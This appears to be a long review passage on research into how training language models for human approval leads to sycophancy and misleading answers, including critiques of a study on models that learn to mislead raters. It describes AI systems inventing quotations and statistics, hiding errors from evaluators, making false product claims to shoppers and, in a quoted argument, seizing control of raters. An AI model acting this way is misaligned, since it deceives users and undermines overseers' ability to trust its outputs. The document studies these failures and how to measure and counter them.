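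Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority is, but larger majorities require far more extreme defeats. If 95% of endorsing responses won 80% of the time, the remaining 5% would have to lose at odds of about 270 billion to one to make B negative. The exception therefore matters mostly when the majority is slim. B determines only the effect of weak optimization.

#### Raters who wrote the prompt

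Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why B might be positive. A rater may like a response that feels supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or the rater may also hold the false belief, so a response that endorses it looks correct.

If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than training on ratings from independent people. This is especially relevant to user feedback, because users normally rate answers to their own questions. Independent raters would help only with mistakes they don't share, so a widespread misconception would still affect their ratings.

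### When looking good takes effort away from being good

Lang and colleagues relate their model to *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) analyse a proxy reward that leaves out things people care about. An omission does more harm when everything draws on the same limited resources, because improving what the proxy includes then takes resources from what it leaves out.

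A small model shows when this makes the proxy reward U and true utility V move in opposite directions. Suppose a response takes a total effort T, of which a goes into presentation and the rest into substance. Let true utility be the effort spent on substance, V = T − a. Presentation is easier to see, so the evaluator gives 1 point for each unit of it and only 0.4 for each unit of substance:

U = 0.4·(T − a) + a.

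If every response takes the same total effort, U rises exactly when V falls. If total effort varies, more of it improves both. When T and a are independent under the base policy,

Cov(V, U) = 0.4·Var(T) − 0.6·Var(a).

Competition for effort therefore makes the first step of optimization harmful only if presentation varies enough compared with total effort.

Now suppose that half of the responses take 4 units of effort and half take 10. Independently of that, 5% put 4 units into presentation and the rest put in none. The covariance starts at about 3.1, so weak optimization helps. As λ rises to about 0.75, high-effort responses replace low-effort ones, and mean true utility rises from 6.8 to 8.2. But once nearly all responses take 10 units, scores can rise further only if more of that effort goes into presentation, and mean true utility falls towards 6. How soon this decline begins depends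 on how much the system can still improve by working harder.

### The argument that biased ratings are lethal

In his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, draws the far more drastic conclusion that perfectly learning and maximizing the rewards that human operators assign "kills them". He says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns to predict their ratings accurately must learn the errors too, and will correctly predict higher scores for the cases that lead people to make mistakes. The forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes his argument in full and debates it.

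One reader of the dialogue gave an example of a systematic error. Most people would say there is no limit to what society should spend to save one child dying of leukaemia. A system that took this answer literally would sacrifice everything else to save the child.

In the dialogue, Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is somewhat wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic, when it might just lose some value where it is wrong. His respondent answers that small errors would be fine, but that ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. Even everyday judgements can be far off, and the respondent gives the example of a day at a theme park where queues took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory.

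The respondent explains how this could become lethal. Wherever ratings differ from what people want, a system gets more reward in training by pursuing the ratings, so training favours a system that aims at whatever process produces the ratings. A powerful enough system of this kind could lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or take over the software and fill its database with approvals.

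Tyre objects that training would heavily penalize anything like this. He also thinks a system might learn not to hurt people before it understood the rating process well enough to aim at it. The respondent replies that seizing simulated raters earns a system a bad rating from the real ones, while seizing the real raters earns it a good one. The same aim therefore produces good behaviour in training and a takeover afterwards, without any long-term plan to deceive. Tyre ends up considering the argument a good guess about very intelligent systems, but expects reality will probably be strange in ways he hasn't predicted.

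The respondent also points out that Yudkowsky's claim is about what would happen if a system optimized hard for human ratings, not about whether training would produce such a system. Another reader thought more optimistic arguments made sense for training like ChatGPT's, but not for much stronger optimization.

Here, perfect maximization means letting λ go to infinity with no limit on KL divergence, for a system whose options include controlling the raters. An actual training run stops at a finite λ and can reinforce only behavior that it finds. Rating errors can reduce true utility long before a system takes control of its raters, so evidence of that reduction would support only part of Yudkowsky's argument.

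#### Kwa's reply

Kwa, lead author of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, disputed the respondent's claim that a reward model must be approximately correct everywhere. He pointed out that if true utility has a heavier tail than the error, selecting ever more strongly for proxy reward raises expected true utility without limit. This requires that true utility has no upper limit. It holds even when utility and error are dependent, if large errors in either direction are rare enough compared with large utilities, because an extreme score then almost always comes from real quality. Kwa added that the same can happen when the error has the heavier tail, provided that both tails are light and the two are independent.

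Another reader objected that writing the proxy as U = V + X suggests true utility is always present in the score and error merely disturbs it. The equation also holds when U and V agree on familiar cases but are unrelated elsewhere. Since X is calculated from V, as U − V, there is no general reason to expect X and V to be independent.

Kwa agreed that independence was "probably the biggest weakness" of his results. He still thought the equation was natural, because X can represent things the proxy leaves out or ways to trick the overseer. He also argued that a trained proxy tracks true utility because of features in the data, not by coincidence. He thought it might be possible to prove something under the weaker assumption that errors are unbiased. The footnote in his later paper, where errors average zero, shows that this assumption guarantees little.

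### Reasons to expect honest answers to win

Being right is often the easiest way to score well. In the CUDA example, hiding errors raises the apparent value of an attempt by

(1 − p)·(5 − 6s),

where p is the chance of success and s is the evaluator's suspicion. With s = 0.5, the gain is 1 point when the installation succeeds half the time, but only 0.02 when it succeeds 99% of the time. An agent that rarely fails has little to hide. The incentive to mislead is therefore strongest on tasks that are too hard for the system, and greater skill removes it only if people don't respond by assigning harder tasks. Similarly, on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, public reward models gave corrections a higher average score than endorsements.

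Errors may also be unrelated to quality, as when tired raters make mistakes in both directions. If such errors are light-tailed, optimization still improves the responses. But random mistakes in the comparisons can do harm. Suppose that, in the example where endorsement wins 54% of comparisons but B is −0.09, raters now choose at random 10% of the time. The 60% preferences hardly change, but the 99-to-1 defeats shrink to about 16-to-1, which hides how strongly raters objected to the dangerous responses. If half of the base policy's responses endorse the belief, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model now scores endorsement about 0.06 higher on average than non-endorsement.

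Developers can also help evaluators or correct for what they miss. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that accounts for what the evaluator can see. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong action, the corrected version chose the best one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so even with unlimited comparisons, developers cannot learn how the evaluator would value each case separately.

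The correction also requires describing the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in this description cause only small mistakes in the learned values, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would be enough to determine those values. Simpler aids include combining cheap ratings with some expensive ones based on full information, and letting evaluators question the system about what it did.

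Early in the dialogue, Tyre describes a weakness of retraining. Raters penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so repeated feedback can turn accidental errors into increasingly sophisticated deception. More feedback from the same raters could make the problem worse, while raters who can see more would catch some of what earlier raters missed. His respondent thinks omniscient raters would largely solve this problem, because pursuing ratings would no longer have an advantage over pursuing what people want. A system trained by such raters could still learn to pursue either one, and the difference might show up only after training.

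### Evidence that would separate the views

Approval rising faster than quality doesn't show that reward error and true utility are negatively dependent, because it can also happen when they are independent. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, optimization raised true utility by 2 and the error by 8. The optimized policy shows deceptive inflation relative to the base policy, even though its responses are better.

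It would be more telling if true quality fell below the base policy's level on the same prompts while evaluators' scores rose, because independent error cannot cause that. Someone with more information than the evaluators would have to judge quality, with a measure that was not used in training. Researchers could also check, as Gui and colleagues did, whether the highest-scoring responses are worse than average, and repeat the check after training.

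Further tests could distinguish the causes. If evaluators overrate responses because they see too little, showing the same people the full record should reduce the overrating. If they prefer agreement for its own sake, much of the overrating should remain even then. And if the system is putting effort into presentation at the expense of substance, giving it more time or computation should recover some of the lost quality.

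These tests work best on tasks with checkable answers. Wen and colleagues (2024), for example, compared human raters' judgements with the correct answers before and after RLHF.

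## The main experiment on misled human raters and its disputed validity

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a language model better at convincing human raters that wrong answers are correct. Earlier studies had deliberately produced misleading behaviour by prompting a model to deceive, fine-tuning it on malicious examples or training it on rewards built to be hacked. Wen and colleagues say they used only "standard, innocuous practices", and the dispute over their results is mostly about that claim.

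### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward records whether an output is correct, so it corresponds to true utility V. The human reward records whether a person working under a time limit judges the output correct. The training reward, which corresponds to the proxy reward U, is an automatic score that approximates human judgement and is practical for RLHF to maximize. The raters in the study took no part in training, so a policy could mislead them only if the tricks that raised its training reward also worked on people.

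One task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question originally had four answers, and three to five people working without a time limit had determined which was correct. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. The other task was APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

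Both base policies had about 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 example answers with arguments. For APPS, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 reference solutions. They then trained each policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, against one of three training rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for QuALITY, which learned from 8,525 human evaluations of answers and arguments
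- a general reward model for QuALITY, which learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response
- a simple rule for APPS, which gave a program 1 point if it passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise.

The rule for APPS came from a pilot study in which raters checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule's scores correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. Actual correctness correlated with those judgements at only 0.49.

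In the main study, 35 freelancers judged the QuALITY answers and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Raters used a five-point scale to give their confidence that an output was correct. Confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Raters earned more for correct judgements, didn't know which policy had written an output, and never saw the same question twice.

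To read all of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, a rater would have to read more than 1,200 words per minute, several times faster than most adults read. The raters therefore had to search for the relevant part or rely on the policy's argument.

### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues had raters judge outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per setting.

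| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little change | −1.8 points | little change |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts mistakes in both directions. With the task-specific reward, it ended above 50%, so the raters did worse than chance.

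The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The QuALITY questions here had two answer choices, so the policy defended the same wrong answer both times, and the increase in the rate must come from the arguments. Each setting had about 100 such questions. With one rating per output, the standard error of each difference would be about 7 points, and the differences range from 18 to 24 points.

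The table also shows where the extra approval went. The raters' error rate is the share of outputs that were wrong but approved plus the share that were right but rejected. Approval minus correctness is the first share minus the second. Adding the two equations and halving the result gives the share that were wrong but approved. For the general reward on QuALITY, that share rose by

(7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points.

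Total approval rose by 9.4 points, so approval of correct answers hardly changed. On APPS, if correctness stayed flat, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs by the same calculation.

Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on APPS, so a few unusually gullible raters cannot explain the results. Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation. On QuALITY, raters used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

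### How wrong outputs persuaded people

On QuALITY, both the base and trained policies invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more convincing. One question asked what would happen if funds moved towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Both policies chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. The base policy gave a general argument, while the trained policy added what looked like quotations from the passage, with precise estimates of the benefit to the British and American economies. A rater agreed with the answer because of the "statement and statistics".

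The trained policy also selected misleading fragments of the real text. Its arguments were more likely than the base policy's to support one answer throughout, with subtler errors of cause and effect. In one example, the base policy's argument started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which a rater noticed.

On APPS, wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, even though the policy had never seen those tests. Wrong programs from the base policy typically failed the rater's first test. The trained policy's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first.

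In one example, the base policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure let raters find the error in a short function. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. If the official pass rate measures true utility, then true utility fell in this case. But in two other examples the trained policy's program passed more official tests than the base policy's, so individual cases don't settle whether the programs got worse.

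Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the policy trained with RLHF, the best probe was little better than guessing, so a detector that works on planted deception may not work on errors that arise in ordinary training. The result doesn't show that the policy concealed errors that it represented internally, because the probe would also have failed if the policy had no such representation.

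### Rewarding correct answers instead

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the oracle reward, which makes the reward error X zero, and had raters judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards.

On QuALITY, the oracle reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not reward better arguments, and unconvinced raters often chose "unsure". On APPS, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the results better. The comparison supports the claim that errors in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong outputs more persuasive. It does not show whether those errors resemble the ones in a normal RLHF pipeline.

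### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code for their ICLR 2026 blog-track critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to extend the study and began by rerunning QuALITY with the general reward model. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained policy chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The supplied pre-RLHF checkpoint already answered B 88.5% of the time. If the correct answers are balanced between A and B, a policy that always gives the same letter gets about half the questions right, regardless of the passages.

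They suspected that truncation was the cause. The code gave the policy at most the first 482 tokens of each story. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can read no more than 4,096 tokens at once, but the code's limit was about 8.5 times tighter. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories did not. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, but it answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

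If the policy has to guess on 87% of the questions and answers the other 13% perfectly, its accuracy is

0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 56.5%.

The base policy already scored about 52%, so RLHF could have added only four or five points. The ceiling may be somewhat higher, because a policy can sometimes guess well from a story's opening or the wording of the answers. Still, the policy had little room to improve by answering more questions correctly.

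The reward models had even less information. During PPO, both received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific model was also trained on evaluations without the story. Neither could check a quotation, so an invented one could receive as much reward as a real one. An appendix to the original paper omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily have taken the list as shorthand.

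These two omissions explain much of the behaviour on QuALITY without assuming that RLHF generally tends to mislead. For most questions, the policy couldn't work out the correct answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so only a more persuasive argument could reliably raise the score. A policy also can't quote a page it wasn't given, which may be why even the base policy invented evidence.

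On APPS, the code truncated roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit could encourage denser programs that are harder for raters to read. In a longer version of the critique on LessWrong, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on APPS. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the QuALITY results. The programming reward is also artificial, since the researchers had dozens of tests per problem and used only two, but a developer with only a few weak tests would create a similar incentive.

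### Rerunning the experiment with the full story

Chandna and colleagues repeated the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 8B because Llama 2 could not process that much text. They also had the policy reason before answering, rewrote the reward model's prompt, and adjusted the learning rate and the KL penalty.

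| Run | Story given to the policy | Story given to the reward model | Accuracy before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | opening only | none | about 52% → about 50% |
| Corrected, Llama 3.1 | full | full | 49% → 72% |
| Ablation, Llama 3.1 | opening only | none | stayed near chance |

In the corrected run, training reward and accuracy rose together. The training curve in the appendix gives similar figures, from 36% to 70%. It includes an early dip, when more responses than usual ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so a small part of the recorded improvement may come from the policy learning to finish its answers.

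In an ablation, which removes one part of a setup to see what it contributes, Chandna and colleagues took the full story away again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while accuracy falls, was still absent. Removing the story was therefore not enough to cause reward hacking in the new setup. This conflicts with their summary, where they attribute the hacking "entirely" to the missing information. The change of model, the new prompts or the new training settings must also have mattered, but they did not test these separately.

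The difference between the original run and the ablation may also be smaller than the label suggests. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 points in the original and hardly changed in the ablation. Wen and colleagues' criterion doesn't require accuracy to fall, only human approval to rise out of proportion to correctness. Human raters never saw the ablation's outputs, so its policy could have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

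The corrected run also gave the reward model more help than the original human raters had. The reward model had a new prompt to judge whether the answer was correct, and tags showed which quotations in the policy's argument matched the story word for word, so invented evidence would have been easier to catch. The run shows that RLHF can greatly improve accuracy when the policy and the evaluator both have the relevant information. It does not test what happens when only the policy has read the whole story, though people who supervise a capable system may often be in the evaluator's position.

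The run also does not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. If they did, to the same degree as in the original experiment with the general reward, raters would approve 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. But wrong answers would fall from 51% of all answers to 28%, so the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from about 24% to 20%. Raters could therefore be misled less often even if each wrong answer were more likely to fool them.

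Chandna and colleagues reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version of QuALITY or the training on APPS. They cite a limited computing budget, since each run with the full stories took eight high-end GPUs about three days. No later team appears to have published a replication of the human study.

### The original authors' reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, the original authors stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. They say they included the reward flaws by design but did not prompt the policy to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. Many training pipelines have exploitable rewards, and in their view that alone doesn't make the resulting misbehaviour intentional. They describe the study as a "model organism", a system researchers build to study a particular problem under controlled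 conditions.

They also defend the setup as realistic. People with little time cannot check a long article for every answer, so a reward model that isn't given the story is in a similar position. Earlier studies of AI debate had also used judges who could not read the whole text. They say truncation is common in popular reinforcement-learning software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, even if the largest AI laboratories can.

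The argument about hurried evaluators has some merit, because the human raters in the study could not have read the passages in three minutes either. But those raters had the passage and could look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier debate studies also had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The need to imitate a hurried evaluator also doesn't explain why the policy saw only the opening of the story.

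A reader on LessWrong objected that the original paper had presented its setup as natural and contrasted it with studies of rewards designed to be hacked. Papers that cited it had understood it that way. The reader thought the evidence supported only the weaker claim that "if you implement buggy RLHF, you might get a misleading model".

The two sides partly agree. The reply acknowledges that intentionality is a matter of degree and that the effect of details such as truncation deserves study. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. They object that these experiments provide little evidence of how strong the effect is when developers train on annotator feedback in a standard pipeline.

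### Did true utility fall?

If true utility V is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the experiments show little or no fall in V, but the error X grew. When human approval is the proxy, X is 1 for a wrong output that raters approve and −1 for a correct one that they reject. With the general reward on QuALITY, mean approval rose by 9.4 points and mean correctness fell by 1.8, so mean error rose by 11.2. This is deceptive inflation by Lang and colleagues' definition, because both approval and overestimation increased.

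The covariance condition predicts flat accuracy when the evaluator cannot tell which answer is right. If the training reward U carries no information about correctness, Cov(V, U) is zero when averaged over questions, so Cov(V, X) = −Var(V), the boundary between gain and loss. This covariance is negative because a wrong answer with the same score as a correct one has a larger error, so it doesn't require an evaluator who prefers wrong answers. Optimization would lower accuracy if the reward model gave wrong answers higher scores on average, and a drop of 1.8 points is weak evidence of that.

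On APPS, by contrast, a program that passes every official test also passes the two easiest, so a correct program always gets the top score and X is never negative. Suppose that on one problem 30% of the base policy's programs are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the two easy tests, and 50% fail at least one of them. Cov(V, X) is −0.06, but Var(V) is larger, at 0.21, so optimization still helps. Tilting keeps the 3-to-2 ratio of correct to wrong programs among programs that pass the easy tests, so under strong optimization 60% of programs would be correct and 40% wrong but passing those tests.

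Exact tilting could therefore never lower correctness on a problem under this reward. If correctness barely rose on APPS, the reason may be that the base policy almost never writes a fully correct program for hard problems, so nearly all the extra probability goes to programs that pass only the easy tests. PPO may also have learned partial solutions more easily than complete ones, or improvements on the training problems may not have generalized to new ones.

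Wen and colleagues report neither the KL coefficient nor the KL divergence of their trained policies. The earlier formula gives the minimum divergence needed to make an event more common. For the increase they observed in the approval rate among wrong outputs, that minimum is only 0.07 to 0.12 nats, depending on the setting. Raters already approved 30% to 47% of the base policy's wrong outputs, so even a strict KL limit could have allowed the increase.

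Whether true utility fell also depends on what counts as utility. A wrong answer that the reader rejects wastes a little time, while one that the reader believes can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a reader acts only on approved answers, gains 1 from each correct one and loses c from each wrong one. With the general reward on QuALITY, the share of answers that were correct and approved rose by about 0.1 points, and the share that were wrong and approved rose by 9.3. The average change in utility per question is therefore about

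0.001 − 0.093c.

If believing a wrong answer harms readers as much as believing a correct one helps them, RLHF lowered the original policy's true utility by about 0.09 per question, even though its answers were almost as accurate as before.

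## Other experiments on training for approval

According to the covariance condition, optimization should increase sycophancy on prompts where a reward model scores agreement above correction, and reduce it where correction scores higher. Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds pressure from a user to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first, then compared the two groups' average scores.

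Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The researchers then split the prompts by which group of responses had scored higher and ran best-of-N, which has no KL term, on responses from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. If true utility means giving the correct answer, optimization lowered it on the first set and raised it on the second.

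This outcome partly follows from the method, since choosing the highest-scoring response should favour whichever group scores higher. But the prediction could have failed, because the responses came from a new model and selection with a large N depends on the highest scores, while the researchers had measured averages. The test therefore shows that the average gap was a useful guide beyond the responses used to measure it.

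The 30–40% figure is less secure. The instruction to support the user also changes a response's tone, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have favoured an encouraging style. One of their example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief. Their list of prompt templates also includes one where the user's suggestion is correct. If the count includes prompts from that template, part of the apparent bias is a justified preference for the right answer.

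They also compared a public chat model before and after PPO and found more sycophancy afterwards. Because they used an existing pair of models, they couldn't trace the increase to the score gaps they had measured.

### Penalizing agreement

In Theorem 6, Shapira and colleagues derive the agreement penalty described earlier, which stops optimization from raising sycophancy above the base policy's level. The theorem sets a separate penalty for each prompt, which is zero where optimization already reduces agreement. Since this would be impractical at scale, they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It controls only the average, so sycophancy could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

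They did not test the penalty themselves. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

To apply the penalty, a developer has to know whether the user's belief is false, because otherwise the penalty would also apply to agreement with users who are right. The developer also has to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues suggest doing so by using a language model as a judge, training a small classifier or reading the policy's internal activations. They warn that a response can endorse a belief through selective framing, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality.

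Even a few missed endorsements can matter. In the earlier example, the base policy endorses a false belief 20% of the time and endorsement earns one extra point, so a one-point penalty keeps the rate at 20%. Now suppose the detector misses a tenth of the endorsements, perhaps because they only imply agreement, so these responses keep their extra point.

| Optimization strength λ | Endorsement rate, no penalty | Penalty with a perfect detector | Penalty with a detector that misses 10% |
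|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 83% | 20% | 42% |
| 5 | 97% | 20% | 80% |

At λ = 5, the detector misses about 94% of the remaining endorsements. A developer who measured sycophancy with the same detector would think the penalty had worked.

### Where the preference for agreement comes from

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that human preference data contain this bias. Five AI assistants showed sycophancy across four tasks with free-form answers. In existing preference data, people were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

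Optimizing responses against preference models sometimes made them less truthful. These results show that real comparisons can reward sycophancy, but not that preference training usually makes a model less truthful overall.

A model could also be sycophantic before anyone optimizes it for approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 saved versions of models from five families, from the base model to the final release. They found two kinds with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version.

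This suggests that the behaviour comes from post-training, but not necessarily from reward optimization. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers rather than to maximize a reward. A model might learn to give way by imitating those examples, or as part of learning to act as an assistant.

When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This matters for Shapira and colleagues' argument that confident base policies resist amplification, because the argument requires a policy to stay confident when the user disagrees, and confidence when nobody objects may not be enough.

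### Feedback before and after the consequences

A wrong answer can do a user no harm or a great deal, depending on what the user does next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this harm in a simulated shop. A shopper wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the products' specifications, but the shopper has to ask about them.

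Liang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to simulate a shopper who decided what to buy and chose which of two conversations had given better service. They used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller assistants. Some runs used PPO with a KL penalty, and others used direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method that also keeps the policy close to a reference model.

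They defined true utility by the result of the purchase:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

During training, the shopper's ratings rose and true utility fell. With PPO, Llama 2 7B ended with a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Since no outcome scores below −1, the shopper must have bought an unsuitable product in at least 71% of the conversations. With DPO, true utility ended at −0.51.

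Here, approval rose while true utility fell below its starting level, despite the KL penalty. Independent error cannot produce that pattern in the optimal policy, so the result is strong evidence that reward error and true utility were negatively dependent in this simulated task.

#### What the assistants told shoppers

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at what the trained assistants said about the cheapest product. They varied what the assistant could see about the feature the shopper wanted and used a language model to classify the assistant's claims. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

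| What the assistant could see | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | Said so after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, the assistant's claims that the product had the feature were correct 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% afterwards. Claims made at random would be correct 33% of the time, so after RLHF the assistant's claims were of almost no use to the shopper.

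The experiment in the last row also addresses an objection to Wen and colleagues' main experiment. In their reading task, the policy often lacked the information needed to answer correctly. In the last row, the assistant had the information and still gave the wrong answer. But the evaluator could not check the specifications, so this experiment does not show what would happen if the evaluator could check them.

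Liang and colleagues also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions about the feature. These estimates changed less than the assistant's claims did. The researchers conclude that RLHF made the assistant indifferent to the truth rather than simply confused. Such indifference is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by "bullshit". This conclusion is less certain than the increase in false claims, because multiple-choice probabilities measure belief only indirectly.

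They also report that RLHF increased several misleading styles of writing, including *paltering*, the use of true statements to give a false impression. These categories are harder to measure, and human raters barely agreed on them. Their agreement scores were between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

#### Waiting for the outcome

*RLHS* remedies this by collecting feedback later. A model simulates the result of the shopper's decision, and the shopper sees that result before judging the conversation. The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by making a bad product sound good.

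With this change, PPO raised true utility to 0.18. The shopper's average rating was 0.41, compared with 0.97 under immediate feedback. The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own, much smaller model, true utility still reached 0.12.

They then had 200 people use versions of Llama 3 8B that they had trained with DPO, half with each version.

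| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings would have given a developer almost no reason to choose the better assistant. The first group's average utility is below zero, the utility of buying nothing, but with about 100 people per group that difference could be chance. The difference between the groups is much too large to be chance. Nobody in the study used the original model, so the study does not show whether immediate feedback lowered utility for real people.

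Delayed feedback also improved truthfulness on some other tasks. On the TrustLLM benchmark, average accuracy on tests of hallucination (making things up) was 0.44 for the original Llama 3 8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on delayed feedback. The corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment supports the same explanation, because there too RLHF improved truthfulness when the evaluator had better information.

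The shop is an easy case for delayed feedback, because one fact settles whether the purchase was a success. Liang and colleagues also analyse outcomes that unfold over many steps. If the evaluator sees N steps, the difference in value between two outcomes can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1)·R / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of reward in one step and γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which each further step counts for less. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the maximum error is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Longer simulations therefore help, but only if they predict the later steps well. The evaluator also has to care about the harm, and a shopper might still approve of advice that hurts somebody else.

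### Targeting susceptible users

Every simulated shopper was about equally easy to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also studied what happens when only a few users reward harmful behaviour.

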